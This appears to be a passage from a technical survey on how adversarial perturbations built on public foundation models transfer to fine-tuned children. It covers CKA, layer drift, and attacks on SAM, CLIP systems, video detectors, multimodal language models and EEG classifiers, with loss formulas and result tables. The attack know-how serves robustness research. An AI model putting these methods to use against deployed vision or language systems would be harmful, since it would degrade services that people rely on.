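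CKA is not invariant to all linear transformations, although *TLDChoiceNet* describes it that way. Suppose an encoder has 768 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and fine-tuning makes one of them ten times larger. CKA between the original and fine-tuned features falls to 0.30, although a linear head could cancel the change by dividing its weight on that feature by ten.

CKA can also be far too high. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) computed it for unrelated random features, with 8,192 features and 200 inputs, and got 0.976. A corrected version of the index gave 0.001. For random features of this kind, the expected score is roughly $d/(d+n)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of inputs. An encoder with 768 features would score 0.79 by chance on 200 images, and would need about 7,000 images to score below 0.1. The inflation is smaller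 for real features because they are correlated, but a high CKA from a few hundred images is still weak evidence that a child stayed close to its parent.

CKA has a more basic limitation for transfer. It compares the values of features on ordinary inputs, while an attack depends on their slopes. If the parent computes the feature $x$ and the child computes $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the two never differ by more than 0.01, and their CKA over inputs between 0 and 1 is practically 1. Yet the parent's slope is always 1, while the child's varies between −9 and 11.

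### Which layers move most

In both image and language models, CKA between parent and child usually falls with depth. The convolutional network fine-tuned on artworks and the vision Transformers in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) both followed this pattern. In the Transformers, the first layer barely changed, and full fine-tuning changed layers 9 to 11 considerably more than LoRA did. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models with their parents and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

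The task affects how much the upper layers move. *SliceFine* (2025) fine-tuned language models at several ranks. On two paraphrase-recognition tasks, CKA stayed high even in the final layer. On sentiment and grammar tasks, it dropped as the rank grew, especially in the upper layers.

How much each layer changes also depends on the parent model. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) fine-tuned vision Transformers of the same size that had been pretrained on different data. Deeper layers generally changed more, but the models pretrained on LAION-2B (a very large public set of captioned images) and on OpenAI's private data also changed strongly in earlier layers. An attacker who assumes that early layers change little could therefore be wrong about some widely used parents.

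CKA would tend to fall with depth even if fine-tuning changed all layers equally, because the features at layer 11 contain the effects of every change in layers 1 to 10. These results therefore don't prove that fine-tuning changes the later weights most. To isolate one layer, a researcher could feed the parent's activations into the child's version of that layer and compare its output with that of the parent's version.

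A layer where CKA drops sharply isn't necessarily the cause of a problem. In the LAION-2B model, CKA collapsed at one layer, but freezing that layer during fine-tuning made the model's score for robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images slightly worse, from −38.1 to −50.1.

Some attacks target low-level layers because the parent model's early features are usually the most likely to survive fine-tuning.

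### How a new head distorts the encoder

Part of the change in features comes from attaching an untrained head to a pretrained encoder. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues studied full fine-tuning from this starting point in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A common explanation of the damage to the features is that the randomly initialised head sends large, unhelpful gradients into the encoder during the first steps.

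The damage comes from training the head and encoder together. While the head is still wrong, the encoder adjusts to compensate, but only in directions that occur in the training data. Large gradients can increase the damage, but the proof doesn't assume them. It covers two-layer linear networks trained in infinitely small steps, and it holds even when the head starts at zero and so sends no gradient into the encoder at the first step.

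Suppose an encoder adds two input numbers to get a feature, and a head multiplies that feature by a weight. The right answer is always twice the sum, but the second number is zero in every training example. If the encoder stays frozen, the head learns a weight of 2 and the model is correct for every input.

If the encoder and the head train together and the head starts at zero, the head settles at about 1.25, and the encoder multiplies the first number by about 1.60 and leaves the second unchanged. The model is right on the training examples, since 1.25 × 1.60 is 2, but it returns 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1). Its input gradient is (2, 1.25), compared with (2, 2) for the frozen version, so fine-tuning has turned the direction of an attack by 13 degrees. If the head had started at 2, there would have been no error to correct and the encoder wouldn't have changed.

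This suggests training the head alone first and then the whole network. Kumar and colleagues tried it on Living-17, a set of images of 17 animal categories. With ordinary fine-tuning, the features of a ResNet-50 moved by an average of 0.0188 on images like the training data, and by 0.0167 on images of other kinds of animal from the same categories. With the head trained first, the figures were 0.0011 and 0.0009, and accuracy was slightly higher, so most of the movement under ordinary fine-tuning was unnecessary for the task.

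The experiment only partly supports the theory. In the linear model, features don't change at all in directions absent from the training data, but in the experiment the features of unfamiliar images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. The difference between the two recipes, a factor of 17 or more, matters more for prediction. Two developers could start with the same parent, data and architecture and produce children at very different distances from the parent, because of a detail that an outsider may well not know.

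### Robustness during fine-tuning

The third measure is how the model responds to small changes in its input. Researchers could compute the gradient alignment between parent and child directly, but several studies instead measured the child's accuracy under a white-box attack.

The largest of these is by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (ICCV 2025). They took one vision Transformer, pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, and fine-tuned it with seven methods: full fine-tuning; linear probing; LoRA; adapters; BitFit, which trains only the bias terms; Compacter, a compressed form of adapter; and (IA)³, which learns to rescale activations. They attacked the model every 50 training steps at first and less often later, using projected gradient descent with 15 steps and a small budget of 1/255.

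On Caltech256, an image dataset of everyday objects in about 256 classes, several methods reached a clean accuracy of about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Part of the early rise occurred because a model with an untrained head gets almost every clean image wrong and can't do better under attack. The later fall is more informative, because the model lost robustness while its clean accuracy held steady or improved. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model learning non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

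To compare methods, they plotted accuracy against robustness for each method's checkpoints, kept only the checkpoints that no other beat on both, and computed the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better balance between accuracy and robustness.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LoRA | Adapter | Compacter | BitFit | (IA)³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
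| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Caltech256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

BitFit did best on the two CIFAR datasets, at 81.5% and 75% above the average of the seven methods. Compacter did best on the other three, at 24%, 34.6% and 57.5% above average. The paper's text attaches some of these percentages to the wrong datasets, but the areas show which dataset each belongs to. The paper also describes linear probing and full fine-tuning as weak on every dataset. That is roughly right for linear probing, but full fine-tuning beat both LoRA and adapters on Caltech256.

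Li and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model, in which training more weights makes a classifier more vulnerable by letting it rely on a larger number of weaker features. Linear probing should have done well under this model because it trains very few weights, but it came last on three of the five datasets. The number of trained weights is evidently a poor guide to robustness.

### Weaknesses that come with the parent's weights

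Li and colleagues tracked robustness during fine-tuning but did not compare the results with models trained from scratch. Zhang, Sang and colleagues made that comparison in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (2021, later published at AAAI 2023). They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on seven datasets in three ways: from scratch, by training only a new head on an ImageNet-pretrained parent, and by fully fine-tuning that parent.

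On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained from scratch and the fully fine-tuned one had almost the same clean accuracy, 95.4% and 95.5%. Under a weak white-box attack, accuracy fell to 57.3% for the classifier trained from scratch and 1.3% for the fine-tuned one. With the parent's encoder frozen, accuracy under attack was zero. On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 60.6% to 89.8% but lowered accuracy under attack from 40.2% to 15.7%. The paper gives the attack budget as 0.5 without a unit, presumably meaning half a step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

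Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models inherit their weakness from the parent or are fragile for other reasons. They built universal perturbations on the ImageNet parent and applied them to fine-tuned classifiers and to classifiers trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models lost much of their accuracy, while the models trained from scratch were barely affected. Both had the same architecture and task, so the inherited weights are the likely cause. In a second test, a universal perturbation built on a finished fine-tuned model also fooled the same model at the very start of fine-tuning, before it could have learned much from the new data.

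They also compared features using canonical correlation analysis, an older similarity index. On most datasets, the fine-tuned model resembled its parent more than it resembled the model trained from scratch on the same task. This is weaker evidence than the perturbations, because *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) recounts that indices of this family failed to match corresponding layers of identical networks trained from different starting weights, a test that CKA passed.

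Fine-tuned models inherited more fragility from the ImageNet model when the new data differed more from ImageNet. On a synthetic dataset of letters, the ImageNet model's features changed about 11 times as much per unit of input change as those of a network trained on the letters. This sensitivity lets an attacker alter the features a lot with a small change to the input. Fine-tuned models were somewhat more robust when the pretrained network was larger. Under attack, they lost an average of 81% of their clean accuracy with the smallest network and 69% with the largest.

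### Whether one measure can stand in for another

Weight distance and feature similarity can rank the same methods differently. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability* found that full fine-tuning changed the weights only subtly but shifted the deep features more than LoRA did. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest channels of the weight matrices and found that LoRA changed them more radically than full fine-tuning did. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites instruction-tuning experiments in which LoRA shifted a language model's outputs, measured by its next-token predictions, less than full fine-tuning did. These studies used different models and tasks, but they don't support using weight changes as a proxy for feature changes.

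Robustness can't replace weight distance or centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure of how far fine-tuning moves a model. Linear probing doesn't change the encoder, so the encoder's weight distance from the pretrained model is zero and its CKA is exactly 1. Yet Li and colleagues report that robustness rose and then fell for all seven methods, including linear probing.

Moving away from the parent can also make a model more or less robust, and the direction may depend on how robust the parent was. Zhang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models were more robust than those that kept the parent's encoder frozen. In *CARTL* (2021), the parents had been trained on adversarial examples to make them robust, and training more than the last few layers quickly destroyed the inherited robustness.

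An attacker also cannot tell from a change in a child's own robustness whether transfer from the parent has changed. In the first-order estimate for an l2 budget, the damage from both white-box and transferred attacks depends on the length of the child's gradient, but only the transferred attack depends on how well that gradient aligns with the parent's. Suppose further training doubles the length of the child's gradient and reduces its alignment with the parent's from 0.4 to 0.1. The white-box attack then does twice as much damage as before, and the transferred attack does half as much.

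The fall from 25% to 10% on Caltech256 therefore does not show whether the parent's perturbations became more effective, became less effective or stayed the same. Li and colleagues ran only white-box attacks and left black-box ones to future work. Running the parent's perturbations against the same checkpoints would show which of these happened in those models.

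## Attacks on published downstream models

In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong fine-tuned a pretrained image model on STL10, a ten-class dataset, and tested the parent's perturbation on successive checkpoints. After five epochs, or passes through the training data, the model correctly classified 95.38% of clean images and 55.02% of perturbed ones. By epoch 19, its accuracy had risen to 97.01% on clean images but fallen to 28.96% on perturbed ones. The perturbation therefore worked better after more fine-tuning, the opposite of what one would expect if fine-tuning simply made a child less vulnerable to its parent's perturbations.

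Ban and Dong fine-tuned public foundation models themselves, while other researchers attacked fine-tuned models that developers had already released. Results in both kinds of study vary a lot from one fine-tuned model to another, often for reasons the studies can't separate.

### An attack on the first layer

Ban and Dong built a universal perturbation by attacking the parent's first layer, because fine-tuning changes that layer's weights least. They measured how far each layer's weights moved during fine-tuning for three parents, and found that weights moved further in layers nearer the top of the network. Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which are similar in photographs of cars and birds, so these layers need little change to fit new data.

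Their basic attack looks for the single pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x \left\| f_1(x+\delta) \right\|_F^2$$

where $f_1$ is the output of the first layer and the average runs over ImageNet images. The attack doesn't compare the perturbed image with the clean one. It makes the first layer's activations as large as possible, which hides the features that later layers need.

They tested their choice of layer by splitting each network into five blocks and attacking each block separately. Attacks on lower blocks caused more errors in the fine-tuned models. On ImageNet, the parent's own data, attacks on the middle blocks worked best.

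An attack's success on the parent model was also a poor guide to its success on the models fine-tuned from it. With a ResNet-101 as the parent, an older universal attack caused errors on 94.62% of ImageNet images and on an average of 59.39% of images across ten fine-tuned models. The first-layer attack caused errors on only 37.44% of ImageNet images but averaged 66.95% across the fine-tuned models.

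Ban and Dong explain this with a quantity they also call gradient alignment, although it doesn't involve the child. It is the cosine between the gradients the attack computes on the parent for two consecutive images. Their attack scores 0.61, and the other seven attacks in the comparison score below 0.13. Across all eight attacks, the score correlates positively with transfer, but only because their own attack is included. Among the other seven, the correlation is weakly negative (about −0.24), and the attack with the lowest score transferred best.

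The main experiment covered 30 models, made by fine-tuning each of three parents on ten datasets. Two parents were ResNets from SimCLRv2, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. The third was a vision Transformer (ViT) from MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. The budget was 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 12.75/255. In the strongest version of the attack, Ban and Dong also optimised the pattern on images of random noise with varying brightness and contrast, to keep it from fitting ImageNet too closely. The table gives error rates under this version for four datasets and the average for all ten.

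| Fine-tuning dataset | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 94.24% | 96.13% | 96.49% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 11.40% | 95.29% | 89.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.60% | 55.03% | 99.43% |
| STL10 | 90.05% | 45.09% | 98.96% |
| Average of ten | 72.20% | 77.80% | 95.30% |

On house numbers, the attack severely degraded the ResNet-50 child but barely affected the ResNet-101 child, which had an error rate of 11.40%. Most of those errors are probably ordinary mistakes, since the weakest attack in the comparison gave the same child an error rate of 7.11%. On STL10, however, the ResNet-101 child made twice as many errors as the ResNet-50 child. The two parents had the same pretraining method and the same type of architecture, so an outsider who knew only those facts and the dataset could not have predicted which child was safe. The tables report only one result per child,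 so some of the difference could come from chance in fine-tuning.

These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness. Ban and Dong count every error on the test set, including mistakes the model would have made without the attack. They also saved the perturbation at four points during its construction, tested all four versions and reported the best result. An attacker who can't query the fine-tuned model couldn't select the best version this way.

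### Surrogates with the wrong architecture

Hu and colleagues attacked more than 20 published systems that use CLIP, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The targets included models that outline or detect objects, write captions, or answer questions about a picture. The attack used only the features of a public CLIP encoder, either the vision Transformer ViT-B/16 or the larger convolutional network ConvNeXt-L.

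In the segmentation results, an attack often works best when the surrogate has the same architecture as the target's encoder, but not always. The table gives the mean overlap between predicted and true regions on the Pascal Context dataset. A lower score means a more damaging attack.

| Target (encoder) | Clean | Attack from ViT-B/16 | Attack from ConvNeXt-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAN (ViT-B) | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
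| ZSSeg-BL (ViT-B) | 46.92 | 8.26 | 6.31 |
| ZegFormer (ViT-B) | 41.27 | 9.05 | 7.64 |
| FC-CLIP (ConvNeXt-L) | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |

The matched surrogate did far more damage to SAN and FC-CLIP, but ZSSeg-BL and ZegFormer lost slightly more to the mismatched one. Hu and colleagues point out these two exceptions, but their object detection results contain five more. Every detector they list with a ViT-B/16 encoder lost more accuracy to the ConvNeXt-L attack, on both new object classes and those in its training data. Most of the differences were modest. Detic, for example, fell from 51.10 to 20.12 under the matched attack and to 15.37 under the mismatched one.

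Hu and colleagues suggest that CLIP encoders of different architectures rely on many of the same fragile features because they all learned to match images with text. Encoders with the same architecture but trained for classification were much weaker surrogates, which supports this explanation. The larger size of ConvNeXt-L could also have helped. Hu and colleagues list each target's encoder but not whether its developers froze or retrained it, so it is unclear whether the exceptions had moved further from the original CLIP weights.

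Hu and colleagues also tested attacks from a sibling model. Perturbations intended to maximise SAN's training loss lowered the score of DeOP, another segmentation model that uses CLIP, from 48.65 to 37.21. The attack on the public ViT-B/16 encoder lowered it to 5.69. SAN itself scored 7.12 under the white-box attack on its own loss and 6.13 under the attack from CLIP. An optimal white-box attack can't be weaker than a transferred attack with the same budget, so the attack on SAN's loss evidently stopped well short of the maximum. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of loss more than whether parents or siblings make better surrogates.

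Question answering was harder to disrupt than detection. LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input, dropped from 54.1% to 37.6% accuracy on visual questions when the surrogate was ViT-B/16. With ConvNeXt-L as the surrogate, its accuracy dropped only to 50.2%. Hu and colleagues suspect that such models base their answers partly on the wording of the question. If so, an attack could badly distort the image features without changing the answer.

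### Simulating an unknown update with noise

The attack on SAM by Xia and colleagues substitutes random noise for the fine-tuned model's unknown corrections. The exact loss shows which perturbations this substitution favours.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the change that a perturbation causes in the output of the parent's block $i$, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be Gaussian noise. At each step, the attack increases the gradient robust loss

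$$L_{GR} = \left\| \Delta_m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \varepsilon_i \Delta_i \right\|$$

A standard feature attack would use only $\Delta_m$, the change in the encoder's final output.

If the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent across blocks, the average of the squared loss, measured with an l2 norm, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{GR}^2\right] = \|\Delta_m\|_2^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\|\Delta_i\|_2^2$$

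On average, the noise therefore favors perturbations that disrupt the early and middle blocks as well as the final features. This partly resembles Ban and Dong's first-layer attack, but it covers the whole encoder. With twelve blocks and a variance of 1, each earlier block has only 1/121 of the weight of the final one, so this average effect may be small unless the earlier changes are large.

The randomness itself may also help, because each step follows a slightly different gradient, making it harder for the perturbation to depend on details of the parent that fine-tuning will change. Xia and colleagues did not compare the noise with fixed weights on the earlier blocks, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

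Their full attack, UMI-GRAT, also starts from a universal pattern instead of a blank or random perturbation. They built this pattern on SAM's largest encoder, ViT-H, using 10,000 ImageNet images and 10,000 images from SAM's own training data. It had to disrupt the features of most images by itself and improve quickly when adapted to a particular image. This preparation happens once, after which the attack takes about 0.36 seconds per image, compared with 0.32 seconds for a standard attack on the same hardware.

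### How the ranking of attacks changes

Xia and colleagues tested the attack on published versions of SAM for medical images, shadows and camouflaged objects. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 10 brightness steps, over ten iterations with a step size of 2. For the medical model, the table gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true organs. For the camouflage model, it gives the structure score, which compares predicted and true object shapes, on COD10K, one of three camouflage datasets in the study. Lower values of both scores mean stronger attacks. For the shadow model, the table gives an error rate, and higher values mean stronger attacks.

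| Attack | Medical: Dice score | Shadow: error rate | Camouflage: structure score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 4.39 | 0.435 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 5.16 | 0.368 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.414 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |
| UMI-GRAT + PGN | 9.62 | 33.98 | 0.358 |
| UMI-GRAT + BSR | 3.61 | 7.00 | 0.385 |

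MI-FGSM is a standard iterative attack with momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. It roughly halved the medical model's Dice score, while UMI-GRAT reduced the score to 5.22. On camouflaged objects, which appear in ordinary photographs similar to SAM's training data, MI-FGSM was almost as strong as UMI-GRAT. On CAMO, another camouflage dataset, the older attack ILPD did slightly better than UMI-GRAT on both measures.

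The best attack on one fine-tuned version of SAM can be among the worst on another, so an attacker who tunes a method on one version could easily choose badly for the next. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while building the perturbation, was the strongest of the five older attacks on the medical model but the second weakest on COD10K. Combining UMI-GRAT with PGN, a method that searches for regions where the loss stays high, weakened UMI-GRAT on the medical model but nearly tripled the error rate on shadows.

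Some of these rankings are more reliable than others. Xia and colleagues repeated the attacks with five random seeds on a smaller set of images. Adding PGN again weakened the attack on the medical model, raising the model's Dice score from 2.01 to 15.64, and again strengthened the attack on shadows, raising the error rate from 10.10 to 16.41. The standard deviations were all below 1, so random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain these changes. But BSR, the best older attack on shadows in the main results, was the second worst of the five on the smaller set. Small differences in the table may therefore depend on which images the researchers used.

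The noise helped the attack most on the medical model. Adding only the noise to MI-FGSM, through the gradient robust loss, reduced the Dice score from 40.83 to 6.34, while adding only the universal starting pattern reduced it to 37.54. On camouflaged objects, the noise made almost no difference and the starting pattern helped slightly more. Xia and colleagues conclude that the noise helps when the new task and data differ a lot from SAM's, because the gradients of SAM and the fine-tuned model then differ more.

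### Why published models do not isolate a cause

The medical and camouflage models differ in encoder size and tuning method as well as data. The medical model uses the small ViT-B version of SAM's encoder and was tuned with LoRA. The camouflage and shadow models use the much larger ViT-H and were tuned with adapters. Any of these differences, or an interaction between them, could have made the standard attack weaker on CT scans.

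The surrogate may also differ in size from the model it was used to attack. SAM comes in three sizes, and the paper doesn't state which one Xia and colleagues used against each downstream model. Size matters even without fine-tuning. MI-FGSM perturbations built on the original ViT-H left the original ViT-B with an average precision of 21.74, compared with 1.24 under a white-box attack. If Xia and colleagues used the larger encoder against the medical model, part of the apparent mapping gap would come from the difference in encoder size.

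The shadow and camouflage models make a better comparison because both use ViT-H and adapters, so neither encoder size nor the broad tuning method can explain differences between them. Xia and colleagues measured how far MI-FGSM moved the encoder's features in the parent and in each child. The features moved considerably less in the shadow model than in the parent, but almost as far in the camouflage model. Either the new data or the new task could explain this difference, but the comparison can't separate their effects. Shadow images are photographs too, so unfamiliar-looking inputs may not be the main reason.

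These studies show that perturbations computed on a public parent model can badly degrade the performance of models fine-tuned from it by others, and that the size of the effect varies widely. They provide only weak evidence about why it varies, because developers choose the data, encoder size and tuning method together, and a researcher who downloads the finished model can't change one while keeping the others fixed.

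### LoRA and full fine-tuning from the same parent

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* includes an experiment that comes closer to separating these factors. The researchers started with three parents, DINOv2, MAE and MSN, all vision Transformers pretrained on unlabeled images. They made two fine-tuned versions of each on ImageNet, one with LoRA at rank 8 and one with full fine-tuning. They then attacked these versions with adversarial images computed on the original parents, using either the parents' features or the loss of an ImageNet classifier on top of those features. The table gives accuracy under attack on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

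| Parent | Attack on | Encoder not tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | features | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | features | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | features | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| DINOv2 | labels | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | labels | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | labels | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while full fine-tuning blocked most of the attack. The parent and the data were the same within each row, so the fine-tuning method (or something that came with it, such as the learning rate or the length of training) must have caused the difference. The table omits the fine-tuned models' clean accuracy, but the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is far too large for clean accuracy to explain it.

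For the fully fine-tuned MAE and MSN models, an attack on labels did about nine or ten points more damage than one on features. The parent and child models had the same task in this experiment, so the attacker's loss matched what the fine-tuned model was trained to predict. For DINOv2, the two attacks were about equally ineffective.

Fine-tuning on data already used in pretraining does not seem to be enough to make a downstream model easy to attack, although the SAM results could be read that way. MAE and MSN were pretrained on ImageNet, and DINOv2's training data included it, yet full fine-tuning on ImageNet still made the attacks fail.

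Full fine-tuning does not reliably protect a model. Ban and Dong also updated the weights throughout an MAE encoder, and their perturbation caused an average error rate of 95.30% across the ten models fine-tuned from it. They allowed larger changes, up to 12.75/255 per value. *Task-Agnostic Attacks* capped the change at 8/255 and also limited the overall distortion to a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 2.55 brightness steps per value. Ban and Dong's cap allows up to five times that typical change.

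The two studies also used different fine-tuning data and recipes, and attacked different parts of the encoder. Ban and Dong targeted the first layer, which changes least during fine-tuning, while the feature attack in *Task-Agnostic Attacks* targeted the final features, which tend to change most. A small budget and a poorly chosen layer might be enough to explain why full fine-tuning looked so protective, but these two sets of results are not enough to tell. Running the first-layer attack on the ImageNet children at both budgets would help.

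Even when the encoder stays frozen, the head affects how well an attack transfers. In another experiment, the researchers trained one head for classification and one for segmentation on the same frozen DINOv2 encoder. Attacking the segmentation head's loss reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 40.6%. Attacking the features of the image patches, without using either head, reduced classification accuracy to 0.1% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. The attack on the segmentation head's loss evidently used part of its perturbation budget on changes that had little effect on the classification head.

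### Video models

The most recent of these studies, *From Pretrain to Pain*, attacked systems built on video encoders. Four of them, ActionFormer, TriDet, DyFaDet and AdaTAD, detect when an action starts and ends in a long video. The first three use a frozen encoder, while AdaTAD's developers tuned its encoder with adapters. The researchers built the perturbations on the public VideoMAE-base encoder, with a budget of 8/255 and only four iterations.

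They added two terms to a standard attack on features. One pushes the features of each perturbed frame away from those of the matching clean frame and towards those of other frames. The other makes the encoder's features for neighbouring frames less similar, which disrupts the continuity that video models depend on. In an ablation on the four detectors, the first term reduced the average precision under attack from 10.98 to 4.00, while the second term alone reduced it only to 9.90.

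On the THUMOS14 dataset, a standard iterative attack cut the average precision of the three frozen-encoder detectors from about 50 to about 7–8. AdaTAD fell from 53.17 to 21.08 under the same attack, and to 3.05 under the strongest new attack. On a second dataset, Charades, AdaTAD again kept more of its accuracy than the others under the standard attack. The size of this advantage depends on the attack, so a developer who had tested only the standard one would have thought AdaTAD much safer than it was.

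BSR barely worked in these experiments, leaving AdaTAD at 52.50 and DyFaDet slightly above its clean score, although it had been the best older attack on the medical version of SAM. The ranking of attacks therefore did not carry over from one family of models to the other. BSR shuffles and rotates image blocks, which may be a bad way to prepare a perturbation for a video encoder that tracks movement.

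The researchers also attacked multimodal language models through their public video encoders, and measured how many correct answers became wrong. With VideoLLaVA, the new attack flipped 79.01% of the correct answers about fine-grained actions but only 13.21% of those about whether an object was present, using the same encoder and budget. An attack on a fine-tuned model that answers many kinds of question therefore has no single success rate for an outsider to predict.

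Adding momentum, a small change to the attack, had opposite effects on two of these models. On three video tasks from the SEEDBench benchmark, it reduced the average success rate against VideoLLaVA from 33.31% to 3.84% and raised it against LLaVA-NeXT from 36.86% to 59.05%. Each task had only 100 videos, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a reversal this large is hard to explain by sampling alone. The two models also use different public encoders, LanguageBind and SigLIP, so the difference could come from the encoders as easily as from the downstream models built on them.

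Some transfer may not depend on inherited weights. At a larger budget of 16/255, perturbations built on SigLIP changed 48.8% of Gemini-2.0-flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT5-mini's on an action recognition task. The paper gives no evidence that either model inherited weights from SigLIP. When an attack succeeds on a model known to inherit the attacked weights, part of that success could therefore come from weaknesses that many image and video models share. Zhang and colleagues could check for this in their ImageNet experiments because they had also trained models from scratch. A similar check for video would need to test the perturbations used against ActionFormer or AdaTAD on an action detector with an unrelated encoder.

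## Controlled comparisons of fine-tuning method and model size

Researchers can study what makes one fine-tuned model easier to attack than another by training the models themselves, starting from the same foundation model and changing one thing at a time. The larger experiments of this kind agree that, on average, perturbations from the foundation model transfer better to models whose encoder was kept frozen, or nearly so, than to models whose developers retrained all the weights. There are exceptions, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the foundation model and the attack.

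### Training a new head or the whole network

Arakelyan and colleagues fine-tuned 352 image classifiers from 21 parent models. They gave each classifier a new classification head of one or three layers, and trained either the head alone or every weight. They used four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford Pets and Oxford Flowers), which makes 16 classifiers per parent. One parent apparently received a second set of 16 for a separate test.

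The researchers attacked each child model with perturbations built on its siblings. Each sibling used as a surrogate represented an attacker who had guessed some facts about the target correctly and others wrongly. Sixteen siblings form 240 ordered pairs of surrogate and target, and all the parents together give about 5,000, so the study's 20,000 comparisons evidently include several attacks per pair.

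Guessing the training mode wrong widened the gap between the transferred attack and a white-box attack the most. Guessing the dataset wrong had the second-largest effect, and guessing the depth of the head wrong had the smallest. Transferred attacks on fine-tuned models with frozen encoders came close to white-box strength. Those on fully fine-tuned models were much weaker, and the number of facts the attacker had right made almost no difference.

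These results are consistent with each other if transfer depends mostly on the shared encoder. When the target's encoder is frozen, a surrogate with a frozen encoder matches it exactly, and an attacker who guesses the wrong fine-tuning mode loses that match. When the target is fully trained, no surrogate has the same encoder, so a wrong guess doesn't lose an exact match.

The paper reports most of these results in charts, but it also gives an analysis of variance for the entropy of the target's output, which is low when the model puts nearly all its confidence in one class. An F-statistic near 1 or below means that a factor makes no detectable difference. For the target's training mode, F was 0.00 on clean images and 1,238.7 on perturbed ones. On perturbed images, F was 0.5 for the surrogate's training mode and 0.36 for the depth of the target's head. F also grows with the number of comparisons,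 so the large value shows that frozen and fully trained targets react differently to an attack, but not how large the difference is.

Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, measured the difference by attacking models that classify EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. Each model had one of three tasks: recognising which of four movements a person imagines, which of three emotions a film clip evokes, or whether a seizure is under way. For each task, they made models from three general-purpose EEG encoders, by linear probing and by full fine-tuning. They tested some models on a person absent from the training data and others on new recordings of a person included in it.

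The attacker has the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class from the same task, but can't query the child. The attack first computes the encoder's features for these recordings and measures how much they vary within each class. It then rescales the features so that directions with a lot of variation within classes count for less. Twenty examples are too few to estimate these variances well, so the attack moves each one 40% of the way towards their average. The average rescaled feature vector of class $c$ becomes its prototype $p_c$. For a new recording $x$ with rescaled features $z(x)$ and correct class $y$, the attack increases the loss

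$$L = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(z(x), p_y)\right)}{\sum_c \exp\left(\cos(z(x), p_c)\right)}$$

with a single step of the fast gradient sign method. The budget is 0.1 after scaling each channel to a standard deviation of 1. In effect, the prototypes serve as a makeshift head for the public encoder.

The table averages the paper's results over the three encoders and both kinds of test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class. The success rate here counts only recordings that the child classified correctly before the attack.

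| Task | Balanced accuracy lost, linear probing | Balanced accuracy lost, full fine-tuning | Success rate, linear probing | Success rate, full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined movement | 37.23 points | 19.21 points | 78.22% | 40.30% |
| Emotion | 29.96 points | 14.29 points | 56.80% | 29.71% |
| Seizure | 28.13 points | 8.57 points | 44.51% | 12.52% |
| All three | 31.78 points | 14.02 points | 59.85% | 27.51% |

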